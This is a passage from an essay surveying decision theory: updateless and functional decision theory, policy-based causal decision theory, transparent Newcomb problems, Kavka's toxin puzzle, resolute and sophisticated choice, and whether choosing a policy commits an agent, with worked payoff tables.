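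Under a condition that Demski calls Eventual Learning, the agent judges policies by probabilities that lag behind its evidence but eventually include every observation. For example, in week *n* it might use only what it had learned by week *n*/2. If it sees the coin land tails in week 10, it pays until week 19 and stops in week 20. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the latest result is never old enough to count, and the agent keeps paying. The lag has the same role as *f(n)* in policy selection, and it is just as hard to say how long it should be. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires the condition. One reader proposed dividing the evidence by subject instead of by age, so that an agent would stay updateless about physical events such as coin tosses but learn from logical facts. Such an agent would keep paying every week if Omega used a coin, but would eventually stop if Omega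 used a digit of π.

The critic in Demski's dialogue objects that an agent who expects to update will want to change itself so that it never updates. In 2024, Demski could answer that nobody had proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch basic results, for several versions of updateless decision theory, on when agents preserve their properties over time.

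Another proposal replaces the average over possibilities with a bargain between them. In a toy example of Demski's, the agent has $500 and Omega will come five times, again with a single coin toss. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails, as in John Nash's theory of bargaining, rather than their average.

| Times the agent agrees to pay | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Average | Product |
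|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

The average is highest if the agent pays every time, but the product is highest if it pays twice. The result for the product assumes that both sides would get nothing if they failed to agree. If the tails side could keep its $500 by refusing to agree, it would have no reason to pay even once, and Demski acknowledges that that side gains nothing from the bargain considered by itself.

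The proposal is still at an early stage. The LessWrong forum's reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, lists three essays on it: the one by Macé and colleagues, Demski's defence, and Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025), which turns the idea of bargaining into a definite rule. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and chooses the policy with the largest product of gains across them. The gain under each hypothesis is measured against the result of simply updating on the evidence. The choice can therefore depend on how the agent divides its prior. If "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails" are separate hypotheses, paying Omega can only lose money under the tails hypothesis, so no bargain is possible. If both results fall under the single hypothesis that Omega tosses a fair coin, the policy of paying has an expected gain of $4,950, and the agent hands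 over the $100.

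## What choosing a policy commits the agent to

An agent who pays Omega $100 after seeing the coin land tails is following a good policy, but she is free to keep the money. Whether her choice of policy gives her a reason to pay depends on what "choosing a policy" means, and people use the phrase for several different things.

### Prediction, intention, constraint and reason

Suppose a professor decides in March to finish every book review he takes on, and in April an editor offers him one. His decision might leave him with a prediction, a belief that he will write any review he accepts. It might leave him with an intention, in which case he treats the matter as settled and plans the rest of the month around it. He might also set up a constraint, for instance by telling a colleague to lock him in his office until he finishes. Or the decision itself might give him a reason to write in April,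 in addition to whatever already made reviewing books a good idea.

Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026) discusses the familiar character Professor Procrastinate, who has strong reason to write a review but predicts that he won't, because he always puts things off. Philosophers tend to concentrate on unhappy cases like his. Hieronymi starts from happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do, and hopes to use them to find what has gone wrong for the professor.

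When an agent is unlikely to carry out the best policy, ranking policies can lead to different advice than predicting what the agent will do. Suppose that accepting the review and writing it is worth 10 to the professor, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing is worth 0. The best plan is to accept and write. But if he gives himself only a 10% chance of writing, accepting has an expected value of 1, so he should decline. A theory that ranks complete policies on the assumption that he will carry them out recommends accepting. Meacham concedes that his own theory, cohesive decision theory, has this consequence. His example is an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but believes she would start drinking if she went. The theory recommends going, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober. Barnett's theory does better here. Its policy node covers only the present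 choice, so setting it to "accept" can leave the professor's chance of writing at 10%, and the theory then recommends declining.

A decision doesn't normally constrain the agent who makes it. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, points out that deciding to do something later doesn't trigger a mechanism that takes control of the agent when the time comes. A person who acts on an earlier decision is still in rational control of what she does, so the decision seems to have authority over her, not physical force. *Making Up One's Self* (2002), a Harvard dissertation, takes a more deflationary view, on which a commitment doesn't restrain the agent, change her situation or give her a reason, and determines what she does only if she renews it when she acts. If that is right, an agent who decides on Thursday to one-box still has to make the whole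 decision on Monday.

Announcing a commitment is different from having one. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) notes that someone can present herself insincerely as committed, because it is possible to be committed "to others" without being committed "to yourself". A good predictor ignores the announcement and looks for the private commitment.

### Whether an agent can choose her policy

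Barnett holds that an agent chooses her policy just by choosing which act it pairs with the problem she faces. This is a good reply to the objection that earlier facts about the agent leave her no choice of policy. If earlier facts about her brain fix her policy, they also fix her acts. The objector would then also have to deny that she chooses her acts, and decision theory would have nobody to advise.

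Barnett's argument about problem–act pairs works less well as support for PCDT. A set of such pairs is abstract and has no effects, whereas the psychologist examined some physical condition of the agent on Friday. By refusing the bill on Monday, she makes it true that her set pairs his offer with refusal. It doesn't follow that she controls the condition he examined. Suppose a biographer wrote last year that she would never sell her house. She can make that sentence true or false by keeping the house or selling it, but she had no influence over his writing it. Barnett needs her choice to extend to the physical system that implements her policy, and his argument doesn't show that it does.

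Barnett also says that an agent who decides what to do in one Newcomb problem in a sense decides what to do in all of them. This is weaker than a commitment. Suppose the psychologist repeats his offer a week later, and the agent, who refused the first time, now accepts. A policy in Barnett's sense is a function, so it can't assign two acts to the same problem. If the two offers count as the same problem, she never had the policy of refusing, whatever she thought at the time. If they count as different problems, perhaps because she now remembers the first offer, her first choice left the second one open. In neither case has she broken a commitment. She can be mistaken about her policy, but she can't violate it, because it describes what she does. To say that she went back on her choice, we have to add something she had when she first refused and that was supposed to last, such as an intention.

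### Behaving as though one had precommitted

An agent who judges policies from an earlier standpoint will often act as she would have committed herself to act at that point. Barnett formulates a principle to this effect: if it is rational to precommit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. He grants that the principle doesn't hold in every case and gives a counterexample, Greaves' Gym.

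On 1 January 2018, a gym offers an agent a year's membership for $600. The membership would be worth $550 to her. In 2017, the gym promised a $100 discount to anyone who filled in a form saying they intended to join. The agent isn't sure whether she filled in the form, and assigns probability *p* to having done so.

| | She preregistered | She did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sign up | $550 − $500 = $50 | $550 − $600 = −$50 |
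| Don't sign up | $0 | $0 |

Signing up is therefore worth 50*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 50 dollars, so she should do it only if *p* is at least 0.5. If *p* is 0.2, for example, she would lose $30 on average. CDT gives this answer. But the best complete plan was to preregister and then sign up, and an agent who did her part in that plan would sign up whatever *p* was.

Barnett avoids this result by dividing policies coarsely. His agent compares being someone who signs up with being someone who doesn't. Neither policy mentions the form, and he gives preregistration a probability of *p* under both, so the value of signing up is again 100p − 50. A critic could insist on separate policies for "preregister and sign up" and "sign up without preregistering". The policy that includes the form would then be best, and the agent would sign up regardless. Barnett replies that the problem rules out this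 finer division. If she is really uncertain whether she preregistered, he says, we are in effect treating that act as independent of the policy she now controls.

This doesn't follow. In Newcomb's problem, the agent is also unsure what the psychologist did on Friday, and Barnett insists that the psychologist's action depends on her policy. His answer to the gym case works because he makes preregistration equally likely under both policies, and the coarse division doesn't guarantee that. Suppose half of all people are the kind who sign up, and 70% of them preregistered, compared with 10% of everyone else. Before she deliberates, the agent's *p* is 0.4. Under CDT, signing up is worth −$10, so the theory recommends against it. But if her policy was in place last year and influenced whether she filled in the form, PCDT uses 0.7 and values signing up at $20, so she would sign up in order to be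 someone who had probably preregistered.

So the coarse division mostly restates the assumption that last year's act did not come from this year's policy. The assumption may be reasonable, since people forget forms for many reasons. But Barnett locates the policy in the earliest system that implements the agent's decision procedure. That system would usually have existed a year ago, so he still has to explain why the policy had no effect on the form.

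He concludes that PCDT follows the precommitment principle only when the agent isn't genuinely uncertain about her past acts. This is still too broad, because an agent who checks the gym's records and finds that she never preregistered isn't uncertain, yet she would lose $50 by behaving as though she had. A better restriction would depend on what other people respond to. The gym gives its discount for submitting a form, and nothing the agent does afterwards can replace the form. The driver in Parfit's desert, however, responds to whether the hitchhiker is going to pay, so being someone who will pay works as well as any precommitment.

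### The armed robbery

Barnett also worries about cases in which irrationality is rewarded. On a policy-based theory, nobody can richly reward an agent for having an irrational policy, because a large enough reward makes the policy rational. A clear case of such a reward would count against the theory. Causal decision theorists offer Newcomb's problem as one, but Barnett thinks one-boxing is rational anyway. He therefore turns to a case that Derek Parfit called Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery.

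A man breaks into a woman's house and hears her call the police, who will take at least fifteen minutes to arrive. He orders her to open the safe where she keeps her gold, and says that if he doesn't have the gold in five minutes, he will start shooting her children one by one. If she gives it to him, he may kill the whole family so that nobody can report his license plate. If she refuses, he will probably kill a child to show that he is serious. But she has a drug that briefly makes people very irrational, and she drinks it. She tells him that she loves her children, so he should please kill them. When he tortures her, she begs him to continue. Threats no longer work on her, and she seems unlikely to note his license plate, so he can only flee.

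Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Barnett agrees that the agent should take the drug but doubts that her later behaviour is irrational. The whole series of acts leads to the best outcome, so he thinks a policy-based theory recommends all of them, including letting the man escape without recording his number. Barnett thinks only a causal decision theorist, who holds the past fixed, would call this last act irrational.

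This confuses an act with its side effects. The drug works by taking away her ability to respond to threats, which makes it a constraint in the strict sense. Parfit mentions a small risk that she will hurt herself or the children while the drug lasts. If she did, that would be a side effect whose risk she accepted when she drank it, not an act her policy recommended. Taking the drug can be rational even if what she does under its influence is not.

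Barnett's claim about the number plate has a different problem. He stresses that the robber can't predict her policy as the psychologist could, which is why she needs the drug as a signal. But then the robber can't tell whether she plans to report him once the drug wears off, and he will flee either way. If she remembers the number that evening, reporting it might lead to his arrest, and it can't affect what he has already done. A policy that includes reporting him is therefore better than one that doesn't. Barnett even says that she should keep quiet if she survives without taking the drug. That would make sense if the robber had spared her because he foresaw her silence, but in the story he can't foresee it.

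### Kavka's toxin puzzle

The drug constrains the agent whatever she intends. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, she has to form an intention with nothing forcing her to act on it. Spohn used the puzzle in arguing that a decision can come before a prediction. *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers 2010) reproduces the original 1983 version, in which the agent wins a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin later that would make her painfully ill for a day. If she forms the intention, the money will be in her account hours before the time for drinking, and she keeps it whether or not she drinks. Kavka ruled out outside help, such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for not drinking.

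Suppose that she would pay $1,000 to avoid the illness. There are four possible outcomes:

| At midnight | In the afternoon | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to drink | Drinks | $999,000 |
| Intends to drink | Doesn't drink | $1,000,000 |
| Doesn't intend to drink | Drinks | −$1,000 |
| Doesn't intend to drink | Doesn't drink | $0 |

Whether or not the million is in her account by the afternoon, drinking would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing. She can work this out before midnight, so she expects not to drink. But it seems impossible to intend to do something you are sure you won't do. Kavka concluded that a person can't form an intention just because having it would benefit her, and that she also needs reasons to do the thing itself.

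PCDT recommends drinking if the agent's policy determines whether she has the intention at midnight, since she then has to choose between $999,000 and nothing. This leaves out the best result, in the second row, where she intends to drink but doesn't. A clear-headed agent can't aim for that result, because if she plans to change her mind, she doesn't have the intention. But someone who sincerely intends to drink and then unexpectedly loses her nerve does get it. The billionaire pays for her intention at midnight, whereas a predictor who paid people for drinking would have foreseen her change of mind and paid her nothing. The values of Barnett's policy node concern only acts, so anyone who applies his theory has to assume that she has the intention if and only if she drinks.

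Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, considers a version in which the agent states her intention and a lie detector tests whether she is telling the truth. Kavka assumed a perfect test, but Wapner reports that existing methods are estimated to recognise both true and false statements 70–80% of the time. At 75%, an agent who says that she intends to drink is believed three times in four if she is telling the truth and one time in four if she is lying. The intention therefore raises her expected winnings by $500,000, which far outweighs the illness. If the test is equally good with true and false statements, intending to drink and then drinking is worthwhile whenever its accuracy is above 0.5005, the same threshold as evidential decision theory gives in Newcomb's problem. Wapner models the choice to find the optimal course of action, but concludes that this action is irrational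 and the model therefore useless to a rational player. This seems right if rationality concerns what she does in the afternoon, because by then she has nothing to gain by drinking, whatever she calculated before midnight.

### Carrying out a plan

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a dynamic choice problem as one in which a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to serving them. Often this happens because her preferences change on the way. In an example from *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), someone plans to watch only one episode of a television series during her coffee break, but once she has seen it she prefers to watch another. Suppose her preferences are as follows:

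| | Value to her beforehand | Value to her after one episode |
|---|---|---|
| Watch nothing | 5 | 4 |
| Watch one episode | 8 | 6 |
| Watch two episodes | 2 | 9 |

The economist Robert Strotz discussed problems of this kind in the 1950s. He said that a person who foresees the change can bind herself in advance or choose the best plan among those she would actually follow. Peter Hammond developed the idea in the 1970s, and theorists now call planning around one's own predicted behaviour "sophisticated choice". A sophisticated viewer predicts that if she watches one episode she will watch two. Her real options are therefore to watch nothing, which is worth 5, or to watch two, which is worth 2, so she watches nothing. A naive viewer plans to watch one, watches two, and ends up with 2. A timer that turned off the television after one episode would be worth up to 3 to the sophisticated viewer,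 because it would raise her result from 5 to 8.

Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that the viewer can do without the timer. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start, and later carries it out because it is her plan. The resolute viewer watches one episode and stops, for a value of 8. She also does better than the sophisticated chooser by the preferences she has after the first episode, which rank one episode (6) above none (4). McClennen defends resolute choice on pragmatic grounds, arguing that people who can choose resolutely get more of what they want and don't have to spend anything on timers.

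It is less clear what she is thinking when the first episode ends. At that moment she values a second episode at 9 and stopping at 6. If the plan has changed these values, she is no longer tempted, and an ordinary chooser with her preferences would stop too. If it hasn't, she acts against her own preferences. McClennen therefore needs the plan to count as a reason, whereas a sophisticated chooser treats her later acts only as something to predict.

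David Gauthier developed a related view about dealings between people. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a straightforward maximiser always defects. Gauthier's constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose also that half the population are constrained maximisers. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other 80% of the time and otherwise both defect, and a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one 20% of the time.

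Constrained: 0.5 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.3

Straightforward: 0.5 × (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) + 0.5 × 1 = 1.2

It pays to be constrained here. If straightforward maximisers could fool the others 30% of the time, it would not, because the figures would be 1.25 for constrained maximisers and 1.3 for straightforward ones. The argument therefore depends on how well people can recognise one another's dispositions. In 1986 Gauthier held that cooperating is rational when it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have. By 1994 he had turned from dispositions to plans, saying that an agent should carry out a plan if this leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because the agent ends up $999,000 ahead. Carrying out a failed threat does not, because it would leave her worse off than if she had never made the threat.

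Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) gives plans a more modest role. For him, an intention settles a question, so the agent doesn't keep reopening it and can plan other things around it. It isn't simply one more reason to weigh against the others, since she could then make a foolish act sensible just by intending it. She should reconsider when circumstances change enough, but not at every moment, since reconsidering takes time and upsets her other plans.

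Bratman's "personal policies" are general intentions. A teacher might have a policy of answering students' emails on the day they arrive. When her child falls ill, she can leave the emails until tomorrow without giving up the policy, because she has only blocked its application to one case. A policy in the decision theorist's sense doesn't allow this. If the function assigns "answer" to every evening and she doesn't answer tonight, she has a different function, perhaps one that makes an exception for sick children. An agent can therefore keep one of Bratman's policies while making exceptions she never foresaw, but for the same reason a predictor can rely on it less.

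In later work, Bratman asked how the agent will feel about what she did once the plan is over. The viewer who stops after one episode will be glad by the evening that she stopped, so she has a reason to resist temptation. The person who drinks the toxin will look back on a day of pain that gained her nothing, so Bratman thinks she should not drink. McClennen and Gauthier, in his later work, think she should. A sophisticated chooser would foresee that she won't drink, and so would never get the money.

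### Losses that binding would prevent

A sophisticated chooser can end up with less than she could have had just because she can't bind herself. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue that this doesn't count against her theory. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She wants as much apple as possible, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which matters far more to her. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion costs her 10. Taking every piece is worth 1 − 10 = −9, while taking the first hundred is worth almost 1.

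Eve does better to take piece 1 than to refuse it, whatever she does about the other pieces. If she takes finitely many others, piece 1 is harmless, and if she takes infinitely many others, she might as well have piece 1 too. The same reasoning applies to every piece. Arntzenius and colleagues say that if she has to decide about all the pieces at once, she should ignore this reasoning and take some large finite number. No finite number is best, since one more piece would always be better.

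If Satan offers Eve the pieces of apple one at a time, faster and faster, it matters whether she can bind herself. Suppose she can't, and she is sure that taking one piece has no influence on what she does about the rest. She might plan to stop after a million pieces, but she is free to revise the plan, and the next piece would still give her more apple. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece. They compare her to an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others say, so he should advise her to take piece 37. They reject the idea that a series of choices can be irrational when each choice in it is rational, because people face decisions one at a time and a norm about the whole series would have no force for them. On their view, agents like Eve lose out "not for their irrationality,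 but for their inability to self bind".

On their view, intentions can still matter as causes of later choices. In their example, Fred has to say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is always indifferent between the two. If forming an intention at the start would make him more likely to keep saying "1", he is irrational not to form it. If he forms it and still says "0" every time through bad luck, he has made no irrational decision.

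Meacham uses the name "Binding Principle" for their position that a counterintuitive result is no mark against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He distinguishes two meanings of "bind". An agent might have extra options, each of which takes her straight to the outcome of some course of action, or she might have the willpower to follow any plan she makes. He argues that only the extra options would help Eve, because if she still follows standard decision theory when she decides about each piece, willpower would let her carry out only plans whose every step the theory permits.

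His objection is that an agent with extra options faces a different problem. In Death in Damascus, for example, the man would survive half the time if he could choose a city by tossing a coin that Death can't predict, but this doesn't help a man without such a coin. Omniscience would also be useful, Meacham says, but that doesn't excuse a theory's bad advice to people who lack it. He accepts a weaker principle, that a theory is not at fault for a bad result that *no* theory could avoid without binding. But some theories do avoid the loss in Eden without binding. His own permits Eve to stop after finitely many pieces, and those of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen require her to stop if she has planned to.

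The Binding Principle is meant to protect standard decision theory, but it would also make the evidential version look better than the causal one. This is awkward for Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. Evidential decision theorists will then take both boxes and usually get only $1,000, which their opponents count against them. Under the principle, this loss is excusable, because an evidential agent who could bind herself would do so before looking. Causal decision theorists don't have this excuse in the ordinary version if the predictor acts before the agent is born, since she then has no chance to bind herself in time.

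Meacham seems right that pointing to a better-equipped agent doesn't defend a theory's advice to this one. But his reply doesn't give Eve a reason to refuse any particular piece, and Arntzenius and colleagues would ask for one. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the conflict as one between repeated dominance reasoning, a model of rationality, and something very like having circular preferences, a model of irrationality. Eve's preferences have no obvious defect, but a trader could exploit her as if they had one.

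### What an agent owes her past self

Brian Hedden's theory of time-slice rationality, set out in 2015, implies that most of these commitments don't bind the agent. On this theory, what a person ought rationally to do depends only on her state of mind at the time, and her past self has no more authority over her than another person does. Eve's successive selves are then in much the same position as the advisers in their cubicles, and doing badly as a group doesn't show that any of them is irrational.

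Past decisions can still be useful to such an agent as evidence. If she finds a note in her own handwriting that reads "don't sign the contract", she should probably trust it, as she would trust a note from a careful colleague who had read the small print. But she learns nothing new about toxins or money from a note that reads "drink the toxin", so she has no reason to obey it. Similarly, an agent who has seen Omega's coin land tails has no reason to obey her earlier decision to pay. Her earlier self thought paying was a good policy because she didn't know how the coin would land, and it is odd to defer to someone who knew less.

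One might answer that she has a duty to her earlier self, but such a duty is hard to make sense of, because the person owed a duty can usually waive it, and an earlier self is no longer there to do so. In *Binding Oneself*, Schaab argues that duties to oneself can give real reasons, but that people owe them to their present selves, who can waive them. If this is right, a person may have duties to herself without owing any to the self who made the plan.

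In the online discussion of updateless theories, proponents of a recent proposal accept much of this, but suggest that theories such as functional decision theory are about commitment, in the sense of cooperating with one's past self, rather than about which act is rational. Everyone agrees that an agent should bind herself in advance never to pay blackmailers who can predict her. She could therefore commit now to always doing whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to doing. After the driver rescues her from the desert, she can admit that paying him gains her nothing, and still pay him out of loyalty to her past self. Proponents point out that people already bind themselves in small ways, as when someone tells herself at night to get up early and then does.

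This makes the behaviour easier to imagine, and it lets a causal decision theorist approve of it without giving up her theory. But the behaviour differs from cooperation in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players still have something to gain. The past self has already been rescued and can't gain or lose by what happens now, so the loyalty has to come from the present agent. If she would hate herself for not paying, her payoffs differ from those in the original problem, and CDT may recommend paying too. If she wouldn't, she needs either a constraint or a further reason to pay, as McClennen's resolute chooser did.

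If the agent makes the general commitment today, it can't cause a prediction that someone made yesterday, even though "what it would have been good to have precommitted to" covers yesterday's predictions too. Proponents answer that hardly anyone has studied them closely enough in the past for this to matter. This is plausible for humans but less so for the artificial agent in Retro Blackmail, because the researcher had the agent's original code before the agent could commit to anything.

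## Whether the best policy settles which act is rational

An agent may agree that a policy is the best she could have and still doubt that she should follow it. Causal decision theorists think the doubt is justified, because they judge whether an act is rational separately from how good the policy is. Updateless theorists hold that an act is rational because the best policy assigns it. The disagreement is clearest in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can see what each act will get her.

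### An empty box in plain sight

In this version both boxes are transparent. The small box holds $1,000, and the large box holds $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the large one. Before she arrives, a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicts what she would do if she saw the large box empty. If he expects her to take only the large box, he puts the million in it. Otherwise he leaves it empty.

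She sees that the large box is empty. Taking both boxes gets her $1,000, and leaving the small box gets her nothing. CDT and EDT recommend taking both, because each theory conditions on what she sees. Demski, who uses the case to defend updateless theories, thinks she should leave the $1,000, because agents who would leave it nearly always find the large box full.

One of Demski's readers objected that this depends on which sight the predictor considers. If he considers what she would do on seeing the large box *full*, nothing she would do in front of an empty box affects him, so she should take the $1,000. The figures support the objection:

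| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Value if he considers an empty box | Value if he considers a full box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the small box | Leaves the small box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Leaves the small box | Takes both | $10,990 | $990,010 |
| Takes both | Leaves the small box | $990,990 | $10,010 |
| Takes both | Takes both | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Demski remarks that the differences between versions matter little on most theories, but here they reverse the advice. His conclusion needs a predictor who considers the empty box, as in the third column. The best policy there is slightly odd. The agent should take both boxes if the large one is full and leave the small one if the large one is empty, which is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990. (In another version, the predictor fills the box only if she would leave the small one whatever she saw. Always leaving it is then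 best.)

So when she sees that the box is empty, the act of leaving the $1,000 is worth $1,000 less than taking it. But the best policy that includes leaving it is worth $979,990 more than the best policy that doesn't.

### Acts, policies and agents as separate subjects

Perhaps nobody has to choose between these two comparisons. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the functional theory is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, the criterion for winning is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play worse than one who follows rules such as not bringing the queen out early. Similarly, a theory can give the criterion for rational acts without being a good procedure for making decisions.

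MacAskill proposes judging acts, characters, rules and anything else separately, each by its own expected utility. He calls this global expected utility theory and prefers its causal form. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, he says, defecting can be the right act even when a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because other people can tell what she is like. Cooperating is then an irrational act that comes from a rational disposition, which is also what causal theorists usually say about one-boxing.

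Demski reports that Daniel Herrmann, with whom he has discussed the matter, holds a similar view. On this view, UDT evaluates policies and the older theories evaluate acts, so it is unsurprising that their answers differ. Cole Wyeth divides the subject further in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*. Action theory concerns the best act. Policy theory concerns the best policy when the agent's surroundings may respond directly to the policy. Agent theory concerns how to build a useful agent out of physical parts, and so must account for limited computing power. When the agent faces the empty box, action theory recommends taking the $1,000 and policy theory recommends leaving it. Agent theory could support either choice. If a machine needed $2,000,000 of extra hardware to work out its best policy, a designer who expected it to face this problem once should build the cheaper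 machine that takes both boxes.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who also thinks that much of the dispute is about language and about what the project of decision theory is. But a reader of the essay complains that settling the dispute this way gives up the word "rational". He argues that people who want to know what to do should rule out a better account of rationality before conceding that they must force their future selves to be irrational.

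That complaint seems fair to the updateless side. The agent at the empty box has one choice to make, and on the reconciling view she should take the money. Someone who holds that view agrees with the updateless theorist about policies but disagrees about the act. Schmied makes the same point in reply to a reader who had compared the problem to the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism, where the best rules sometimes require an act that isn't best. Schmied answered that proponents of functional and updateless theories make a much stranger claim, that the locally irrational act is the correct one.

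Demski doesn't think we can so easily judge acts, policies and procedures separately. He points out that a follower of CDT or EDT who could choose a procedure for later problems would often choose something like functional decision theory over her own theory, whereas a follower of functional decision theory would keep it. He thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should consist of the best acts. MacAskill can reply that which procedure is best depends on the world. If people burned followers of functional decision theory at the stake, he would hope that his child adopted any other theory, but this would have no bearing on which acts are rational.

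### Ignoring what one can see

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the theory evaluates acts by imagining situations the agent knows she isn't in. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain never to face blackmail again. Under the theory, the rational act may be to refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this person is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

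The theory doesn't always recommend refusing. If ruin costs $100,000 and anyone who would pay is sure to receive a demand for $1, refusing has a lower expected cost than paying only when the blackmailer has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of threatening someone who would refuse. When a reader made a similar point, Schwarz accepted that the advice depends on how reliable the blackmailer is. But he needs only one level of reliability at which a victim can be blackmailed and the theory still recommends accepting ruin over paying $1.

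MacAskill turns the objection into a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state she is in and what each act would yield, she should choose the act with the highest utility. Leaving the $1,000 violates this principle. His example, Bomb, has much higher stakes. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in Left if the simulation chose Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the prediction was Right.

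CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. Functional decision theory recommends Left, because an agent who takes Left even when she sees a bomb will almost certainly never see one. If avoiding the fire is worth B dollars to her, that policy has an expected cost of B / 10²⁴ dollars. The policy of taking Right has an expected cost of almost $100, since the predictor will foresee it and plant the bomb. Left is therefore the better policy unless B is above 10²⁶.

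These figures assume that the simulated agent also sees a bomb. If she instead sees an empty Left box, she takes it, and the predictor plants no bomb. The best policy is then to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. A real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made a rare mistake, and everyone can agree that she should pay to take Right. Bomb is therefore a counterexample only if the predictor asks what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, just as the theories disagree about the transparent boxes only if the predictor asks what she would do on seeing an empty box.

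*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* answers that MacAskill considers only the one case in a trillion trillion where the policy fails, and ignores the rest, where it saves the agent $100. Demski similarly compares the agent to a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. But unlike a gambler who has already lost, the agent in front of the bomb can still take Right, and she has to decide what to do now that the odds have gone against her.

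Schwarz also doubts that followers of functional decision theory do better. Those who take the $1,000 are always richer among agents looking at an empty box, but those who would leave it are much richer on average among all agents who enter the game. He prefers to compare results across a wide range of decision problems "no matter how these problems came about", and thinks that selfish followers of CDT generally win by that test. He admits that he can't prove his test is the better one. The test seems to assume what is in dispute, since it ignores how an agent's policy affects the problems she faces.

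Schwarz adds that one can get many of the benefits without a new theory. A designer could give an agent that follows causal decision theory enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in to blackmail, and blackmailers would leave it alone. That pride wouldn't make the agent leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise in a world like ours.

Another of his cases, Procreation, shows that the functional theory can make an agent choose as if he were also settling other people's choices. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he might never have been born, so under the theory he should have them. Suppose that a happy life is worth 50 to him, a miserable one 10 and never existing 0. He should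 then have children if he is more than 80% confident that his father's choice matched his own. Schwarz's critics reply that the father can't have faced quite the same choice, because the same reasoning would then apply to every earlier generation. Schwarz answers that the case requires only some evidence that the choices were the same.

MacAskill has further objections to the links this reasoning relies on. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. He isn't running anybody's algorithm, so the functional theory would apparently recommend taking two boxes, although the reasons for taking one seem just as good as when he is. Demski thinks the theory's proponents could accept this. MacAskill also imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. The two machines compute the same function if the sign's meaning is reversed there,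 and different functions if it means what it does here. He thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which is true, and so nothing determines whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm.

### How an agent gets into a decision problem

In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski proposed that nobody should state a decision problem without having in mind a definite way of putting agents into it. He has since built this rule into a set of definitions. A decision-point consists of an agent's beliefs and desires at some moment and the acts open to her. A decision procedure takes a decision-point and returns an act. A decision problem is a process, possibly involving chance, that takes *any* decision procedure and produces a course of events and a payoff. The process may run the procedure at several decision-points, but it has no access to the procedure's code.

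Standing in front of an empty box is only a decision-point. The corresponding decision problem has three steps. The process first asks the procedure what it would do on seeing an empty box. It then fills the large box or leaves it empty, matching the answer 99% of the time. Finally it shows the procedure the actual boxes and pays out. Running this process on different procedures gives the third column of the table, and the procedure that leaves the $1,000 gets the highest average. (The definition also avoids MacAskill's calculators, because whoever states the problem has to say where it consults the procedure. It doesn't tell us which physical predictors fit the description.)

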